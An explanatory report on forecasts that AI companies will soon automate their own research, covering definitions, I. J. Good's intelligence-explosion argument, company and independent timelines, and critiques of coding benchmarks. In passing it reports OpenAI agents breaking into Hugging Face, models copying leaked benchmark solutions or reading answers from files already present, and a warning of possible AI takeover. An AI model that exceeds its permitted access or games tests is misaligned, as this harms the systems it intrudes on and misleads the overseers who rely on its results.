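# Claims that AI companies will soon automate their own research, and the evidence for them

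## What does automating AI research mean?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of making better AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, already use their own models for this work. Anthropic has written that a future model may be able to do all of the work of building its own successor. Much of the public evidence that this could happen comes from programming, where AI has improved very quickly. Critics respond that programming is only part of a researcher's job, and that AI may not improve as much at the rest.

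The work as a whole is called AI R&D, for research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses its model Claude, divides it into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training of models. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and deciding which ideas to try next.

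### How a research idea becomes part of a model

A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Training first adjusts those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training turns the network into a system that answers questions, writes programs and works through tasks. A "frontier" model is one of the most capable of its time. Training one can take months and a vast amount of computing power, or "compute", so companies test ideas on small models first.

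In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) attribute progress in AI to two sources, more compute and data, and better software. Their definition of software includes the structure of the network, the training method, the quality of the data and the tools around the finished model. The example that follows is an invented but ordinary idea about data.

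Suppose a researcher notices that a model often drops a correct line of reasoning halfway through a long mathematics problem, and suspects that its training data contain too few long solutions. Forming this hypothesis takes no code, and neither does deciding whether it deserves a week of work ahead of other ideas. The researcher then designs a test by deciding how many long solutions to add, what to keep the same, and what result would count against the hypothesis.

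Someone then has to write a program that collects and filters long solutions, change the training code to use them, write an evaluation that scores models on long problems, and find the bugs in all three. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves, can do much of this. Once the code is ready, the researcher trains two small models, one with the extra solutions and one without. While the models train, people or agents watch for crashes and repair them, which is partly coding, and otherwise wait.

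Suppose the model with the extra solutions scores three points higher. The gain may come from the length of the solutions, or from more mathematics of any kind. It may be luck, and disappear when the experiment is rerun with different random numbers. It may also not hold for larger models. Settling these doubts usually takes more code and more experiments, but deciding which to take seriously takes judgement. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. If the idea passes these checks, the team repeats the test at larger scales and someone decides whether to include it in the main training run. Engineers then merge it with many other changes, which is again coding work, and the run begins.

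OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same route, and adds that a failure at any step can hold back the whole process. OpenAI divides the work into six phases, borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Building involves the most coding, running and analyzing involve some, and the other three involve little. Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than 60 tasks because the standard American catalogue of occupations describes a computer scientist's duties too vaguely to show which of them AI has taken over.

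### Four claims that sound alike

A statement that AI is automating AI research can mean at least four things, and they differ in what they leave to people.

| Claim | Who picks the problem | Who designs the experiments | Who writes the code and runs the experiments | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | People | People | AI writes; people direct and run | People |
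| AI carries out experiments that people choose | People | Mostly people | AI | People |
| AI runs whole research projects | People or AI | AI | AI | AI during the project, people afterwards |
| AI builds its successor with no human involved | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. People could still have come up with every idea behind that code.

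The companies also report that AI carries out experiments for them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still step in on many of the longer tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

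There is less evidence that AI can run whole projects. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents always knew what counted as progress. The researcher in the invented example above had no such rubric, and much of the difficulty was in working out how much a three-point gain mattered.

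Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that AI can build its successor alone. Anthropic calls this stage "closing the loop" and writes that it has not arrived and is not inevitable. Eth and Davidson set the threshold at systems that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision, may not meet that threshold. Such a system could run whole projects and still fall short of full automation, in which no human takes part.

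Anthropic's essay presents automation as a single series of stages, from staff typing code on laptops in 2021 to agents that train new models at some date marked "20XX". This can make different claims easy to mix up, because each stage seems to be more of the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) instead distinguishes cases by who or what checks the improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal such as a test suite may do the checking while people audit the outcomes, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review.

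Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed standard set from outside and whose outcomes people still audit. Very few study systems that also rewrite the standard. The survey covers only published work, and the companies do not publish everything, so their internal practice may be further along. The distinction matters for the four claims because going from "AI writes the code" to "AI builds its successor" involves letting AI decide what counts as better, which is different from having it write more code.

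### I. J. Good and the "self" in self-improvement

The idea that machines might design their own successors goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was constructed and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. Because a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

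Three years later Good gave the argument its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".

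The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the steps of this reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). In his reconstruction, a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than anything humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for the next machine, and the one after it. Chalmers adds the conditions that intelligence can be compared between systems and that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate decision stops the machines from using their abilities.

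The machine in Good's argument is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. Today's argument begins with systems that are very good at one part of that research. Only evidence can settle whether they can do the other parts or will learn to, and Good's reasoning doesn't apply to them until the evidence shows that they can.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it, along with the idea of a "seed AI" that sets off the explosion. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that rewrites its own code. Present-day language models don't improve themselves this directly. Their abilities lie in billions of tuned numbers that neither they nor their makers can read like a program, and AI that helps with research mostly prepares data, adjusts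 settings and writes code for training a different model. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "hard" when an AI modifies itself and "easy" when AI systems take over from human researchers and develop other, better AI.

Most current discussion is about the easy version, and there was a lot of it in mid-2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted" on social media after Anthropic published its essay, while many observers pointed out the gap between agents that write code on request and agents that manage the entire enterprise.

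Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. OpenAI says that its people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company is therefore directing improvements to its own line of products. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a similar view. Some observers compare AI tools in human-driven research to modern programming languages, which spared programmers from writing machine code. Others see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in the same tools.

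Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind answer the complaint about the word "self" in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They use it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as a name. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly models the whole R&D system, including human researchers. Two quantities matter in that model: how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, and how long the improvement takes to have that effect. The feedback can be strong even when it depends on people, provided that they evaluate and incorporate the AI's contributions efficiently.

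The critics are right about the word, but a loop that depends on human work could still speed up. The structural definition is too easy to satisfy. Genewein and colleagues count automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design as weak recursive loops already at work, yet few people, if any, expect these alone to cause an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully points out that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

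### From benchmark scores to full automation

The public case that AI research will soon be automated rests on a series of inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold. AI models score higher and higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they seem to be getting better at coding. If they are, each researcher who uses them should produce more research, a gain known as researcher uplift. That in turn should make the company's AI development as a whole go faster, which is called R&D speedup. The final inference is that if this continues, AI will end up doing all of the work. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, follows a version of this path, from skill at coding to the core skills of science and on to AI R&D.

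Benchmark scores may overstate coding ability, or ability in general. Salvaggio points out that benchmarks can include only problems that suit a test, usually ones with answers that a program can check. Companies also train their models on such problems, so the models really do improve, but they improve most where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks measuring the length of tasks AI can complete leave out many of the tasks in AI research.

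Better coding may add less to research than the volume of code suggests. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, warns that AI may use more lines to do the same job, and that people with a coding agent produce things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Even when the code is useful, producing it faster speeds up only the coding, and the tasks that AI has not sped up limit the total gain. But essentially all the AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected that automating the engineering would be enough to accelerate AI R&D substantially, though they disagreed about how good the engineering would have to be.

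When researchers become more productive, their company's progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. Kwa thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic said the speedup in its overall progress was "well short" of a doubling. Both can be true, because if researchers devise and code twice as many experiments, the company may have enough chips to run only some of them.

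A company can speed up its research with AI and still need people. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Anthropic thinks that, most likely, AI will do most of the development while humans continue to set directions and judge results. It adds that AI might lack research taste only for a time and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. This is a reasonable argument from analogy, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measured gain in coding.

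If one step in the argument fails, later steps may still hold, because some of them have their own evidence. For example, a company that measured its researchers' output directly would not need benchmarks to show uplift. Even a perfect score on every coding test would not establish the later steps. Full automation would also not in itself be the intelligence explosion Good described. Eth and Davidson treat that as a separate question, because the easiest discoveries come first, a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models takes time to train. They think the feedback loop could plausibly overcome these obstacles, but their argument relies on an economic model and data on past software progress.

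## Who predicts that AI research will soon be automated, and by when?

Several people and companies have predicted dates for the full automation of AI research, or for something close to it. The dates range from 2027 to after 2030. The forecasters include AI company executives, independent researchers and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of them are predicting different events.

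### Jack Clark and Anthropic

In May 2026 Clark put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. His essay describes the event in two slightly different ways. Near the start it is AI R&D with no human involved, by which he means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end it is a frontier model that can train its own successor. The second version is looser because training is only part of building a model, but stricter because it requires a frontier model. Anyone checking the forecast in January 2029 would need to know which version applied and whether to count a system that could probably do the job but that no company had allowed to try.

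Clark puts the probability of full automation in 2027 at about 30%, and his estimates imply roughly another 30 percentage points for 2028. If it doesn't happen in 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is therefore about 0.30/0.70, or 43%. He also expects a cheaper demonstration within a year or two, in which a model well behind the frontier trains its successor from start to finish.

Clark bases the forecast on public information, mainly benchmark scores, research papers and released products. He concludes that AI can already automate much of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, but he argues that the field rarely depends on brilliant ideas. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and that an AI with little creativity could do the same, though it would make slower progress than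 one with new ideas.

Clark admits there is little evidence that AI can be creative. People still cite a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo made ten years ago as the example of machine insight, and he counts the lack of a newer example as weak evidence against his view. He doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because it may require creativity. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he thinks that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach that people would have to fix.

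Anthropic gave no date or probability in its June 2026 essay, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro. The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more compute and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. In the second, which it considers most likely, AI does most of the development under human direction. In the third, which it calls plausible, AI systems build their own successors and the supply of compute largely determines how fast they improve.

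This position is more cautious than Clark's own. He gives better than even odds by 2028 to an event that Anthropic's essay treats as a possibility beyond the likely path. The two views are compatible if the second future is a short stage on the way to the third, but Anthropic doesn't say how long that stage would last. It comes closest to giving a date when it extrapolates METR's public trend in task length, which suggests that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks. A system could do that and still need people to choose its tasks.

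### OpenAI's goals and Google DeepMind's caution

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals with dates in a livestream in October 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company expected to have a research assistant as capable as an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the second deadline as March 2028. OpenAI gave no probability for either goal, and it can influence whether it meets them.

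On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Its definition of an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days but sets no success rate, so an agent that finishes a three-day task once in five attempts could qualify. In OpenAI's data, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows human direction, but the intern still needs a good deal of supervision on tasks much shorter than a few days.

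OpenAI also reported strong progress towards the second goal, which it now describes as a researcher that can work "under human supervision". This sounds milder than "fully automated", but that phrase was Bellan's, so the goal itself may not have changed. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Clark calls Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the three leading companies and quotes its view that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". This statement gives no date and covers only alignment research, the part of AI R&D that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

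### Forecasters outside the companies

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He explained why in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). New models had exceeded his expectations, and in his own trials AI agents had completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large programming projects whose results were easy to check.

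Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI R&D than to go back to the AI of 2020. Humans could still be contributing at that point. He gives perhaps a 26% chance of full automation, the point at which firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. His median date for parity is early 2031.

Greenblatt is more pessimistic than Clark largely because of research taste. In his experience, AI systems make poor choices when results are hard to check, and this has improved more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He thinks that at the current rate, AI is at least several years from matching the taste of top human experts. But he thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a lot. He warns that his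 numbers are unstable and mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had also examined an earlier prediction by Anthropic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He found it unclear how likely Anthropic considered this, since some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others did not. He expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027.

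Surveys give a broader range of opinion, though from small groups. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", so called for their accuracy in forecasting competitions. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, as measured by effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

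The experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The superforecasters' median was 8%. This would require much faster growth than before. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold a year.

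Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached certain milestones. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. When they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling of progress more likely than not, but even then some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR presents the results as only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently.

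For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. They disagreed about how long this would take. Most of those at frontier companies thought the path was clear, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

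The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the views of researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about one in seven of whom agreed to take part, and found some of the invitees by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". People who write about an idea are probably more likely to take it seriously, although the search also turned up critics and the interviewers deliberately looked for dissenters. Participants were also given a broad definition, which covered any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. By late 2026, tools in daily use at Anthropic and OpenAI already fit that definition.

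### Forecasts revised since September 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

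The largest revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. In August, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

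The group had also revised its forecasts earlier in the year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had changed little and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts much more, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason. The new dates depend heavily on findings about one company, and outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence behind those findings.

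Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not work on the assessment, had previously given early 2030 as her median date for parity in AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also quotes Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause, so a company could meet it while people still made every major research decision.

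The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, thinks there is somewhat less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting, and asks why they needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He lists different meanings of AI "timelines", from when the first system gains a given ability to when human decisions no longer affect the outcome. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a different event from the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

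Clark was also speaking in stronger terms by October, when he told economists and policymakers that "the singularity is here" (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). He meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole and that the pace would increase in the coming years. This can be true even if no AI system can build its successor.

### Why the dates cannot be compared directly

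The table sets out what each forecast would require.

| Source | Event | Date and probability | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor with no human involved | About 30% by the end of 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 | Public benchmarks and papers |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI builds its successors | Plausible; no date | Public benchmarks and company data |
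| OpenAI, September 2026 | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal for March 2028; no probability | Company data |
| Redwood Research, early 2026 | Firing all humans in AI R&D would slow it by only about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Judgement, informed by trials and benchmarks |
| METR, 2025 survey | Two years of progress match those from 2018 to 2024 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | Judgement |
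| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | AI contributes meaningfully to frontier models | No agreed date | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement, relying heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Suppose that by the end of 2028 a frontier model has trained its own successor in a trial run. AI also carries out most research projects at the company that made the model, but a few senior people still choose which projects to pursue, and progress would fall by a quarter without them. OpenAI would say that the company had a supervised AI researcher. The company would meet Clark's second definition but not Greenblatt's definition of full automation. Whether progress had tripled would depend partly on how many chips the company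 had for experiments.

Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26% could both be reasonable estimates because their definitions differ, but the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Clark thinks AI may be able to automate its own development without radical new ideas, while Greenblatt thinks full automation probably requires a level of judgement that AI is acquiring slowly.

### Do the companies gain from these claims?

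Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that frontier companies answer to investors and so have an incentive to overpromise and exaggerate what their systems can do. Bellan's report pointed out that Altman announced OpenAI's two goals on the day the company completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Clark entered the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026 with a fortune of $15.5 billion, according to a Chinese profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). Predictions may also be skewed without any intent to mislead, because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, as some interviewees who work there acknowledged.

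One reply is that the same companies also ask for ways to slow down, which would be odd for a firm that only wanted to attract investment. Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expects that it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This commitment places little burden on Anthropic for now, because no systems exist for verifying a pause. OpenAI made a more concrete sacrifice when it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported the pause alongside OpenAI's claim to have built its research intern, and noted that the claim was true by the company's "own metrics".

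Some people who don't sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. The AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to pause, now predicts earlier dates than Clark does. But its latest revision relies on evidence from inside Anthropic, so the forecast is only partly independent of the companies. Academics have incentives too. Some told Field and colleagues that their profession rewards criticism, and one said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher dismissed as a crackpot.

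Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasters' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. This suggests treating their dates for automated AI research as somewhat early, but not dismissing them. However, AI research was not fully automated during that period, and people who predict the next model's abilities well may not be as accurate about an event that has never happened.

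The objection about commercial interest applies most strongly to OpenAI's claim to have met its first goal, because the company chose and defined the goal and measured the result itself. It applies less strongly to Clark's forecast because, although he has a great deal of money at stake, he relies on public benchmarks, and anyone can check what they measure.

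## What do the coding and research benchmarks show?

Clark's forecast is based largely on benchmarks, several of which Anthropic's essay also uses. Much of the argument depends on five of them. Scores rose steeply on four, but the fifth, PostTrainBench, is too new to show much of a trend.

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Latest score | Closest part of AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in a real program | About 2% (2023) | 93.9% (spring 2026) | Repairing and extending code |
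| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Rerun a published study's code and report the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) | Running an existing experiment |
| MLE-bench | Enter a past machine-learning competition | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) | Building a model for a fixed target |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small language model further to raise its score on one benchmark | None | 25–28%, against 51% for human-tuned models (April 2026) | The later stages of training |
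| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) | Making training code efficient |

### SWE-bench, from bug report to passing tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from the public history of 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python. Each task is based on a problem that one person reported and another fixed, adding tests for the fix. About 90,000 proposed changes yielded 2,294 tasks. The AI receives the report and the project's pre-fix code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that the human fix made pass, along with older tests that should still pass. The AI gets credit only if every test passes.

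One of the simpler tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the text. Grosse suggested replacing it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

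To solve this task, an AI has to find the file containing the pattern, which appears twice, and replace `$` with `\Z` in both places. The grader then runs Django's tests, which check that valid usernames are accepted and invalid ones are rejected. One of the invalid names is "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The old pattern accepts this name, so the test passes only after the fix. Most tasks need more than a two-line change. The human fixes average about 33 lines, and few of the reports state their solution as plainly as this one.

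The early and late SWE-bench scores come from different versions of the test. Claude 2 scored about 2% on the original 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a set of 500 tasks, chosen after 93 software developers had checked 1,699 of the originals. They rejected 68%, mostly because the issue report was too vague or the tests might fail a valid fix. Clark doesn't say which version the 93.9% comes from, but it is almost certainlyVerified, which had long been the standard by then. The change matters because GPT-4o scored 16% on the original tasks and 33.2% on Verified.

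The way people ran the models also changed. Claude 2 could not open files or run code. A keyword search chose some files for it to read, and at one setting the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Later models worked as agents inside software, called a harness or scaffold, that let them explore the project and try things out. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier set of 300 SWE-bench tasks, depending on the harness. The models of 2023 were therefore better at this work than the 2% score suggests, and part of the later rise came from better harnesses. But even from a starting point near 30%, a rise to 94% is large.

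### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

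The tasks and their solutions are also on public websites, where AI companies collect training data. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of the Django username task, the model reproduced details of the task description and the patch exactly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the fixes for other tasks in similar detail.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and leaks seem to matter at the top of the scale. OpenAI's 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so even if all 30 were among those 82, it must have passed about 50 others that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have inferred what the tests required from conventions in the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought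 almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a feature that Django added later. Gains above roughly 84% are therefore weak evidence of better programming.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. After the firm replaced Pro with a different test, GPT-5.5 rose from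 65 to 76 points on its coding index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8.

### Would the project accept the patch?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, may reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes.) The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR compared the approval rate for AI patches with that figure instead of 100%.

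Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches had messy code or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. METR also saw signs that the share of patches maintainers would accept was rising more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weaker when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

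Newer tests try to measure this kind of quality directly. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks and define what they would accept. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the most capable models struggle. Snorkel AI publishes scores for a test of whether code stays correct and clean as a program grows in stages. GPT-6 Astra completes about 16% of the stages on the strictest measure and 69% on a looser one. Models that score near the maximum on SWE-bench still have considerable room to improve as programmers.

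### CORE-Bench and the rerunning of research

Researchers often need to run someone else's experiment before they can build on it. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI can do this, using 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, half of them reserved for the final evaluation. At the hardest level, the AI gets a paper's code, data and a short file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. Every answer must match what Siegel and colleagues got when they ran the code themselves, with some allowance for random variation.

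The best score on CORE-Bench rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by one of the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the standard harness, which was also used for the original score, and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Correcting the grading raised the latter score to about 95%. Roughly 21 of the 74 points gained came from using a better model in the old harness, 36 from the new harness and 18 from regrading.

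This division probably understates the model's contribution. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 51% in the standard harness and only 42% in Claude Code, so the new harness does not raise every model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the companies' harnesses had no advantage over METR's simpler ones on METR's own tasks. The regrading also corrected real mistakes. Some of the tests had penalised tiny differences in rounding, and one paper needed a dataset that was no longer online. The final score is therefore more accurate, but the rise from 21.5% to 95.5% overstates how fast the models themselves improved.

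Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found faults that had made the test too easy, which they describe in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. In 20 tasks an agent could take a shortcut, typically by reading the answer from a file that was already there. Even so, AI has become very good at this task. After the team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, the best agent solved all 39 in the corrected set. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a further set, drawn mostly from engineering, physics and economics. In a small experiment with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce results as people working alone.

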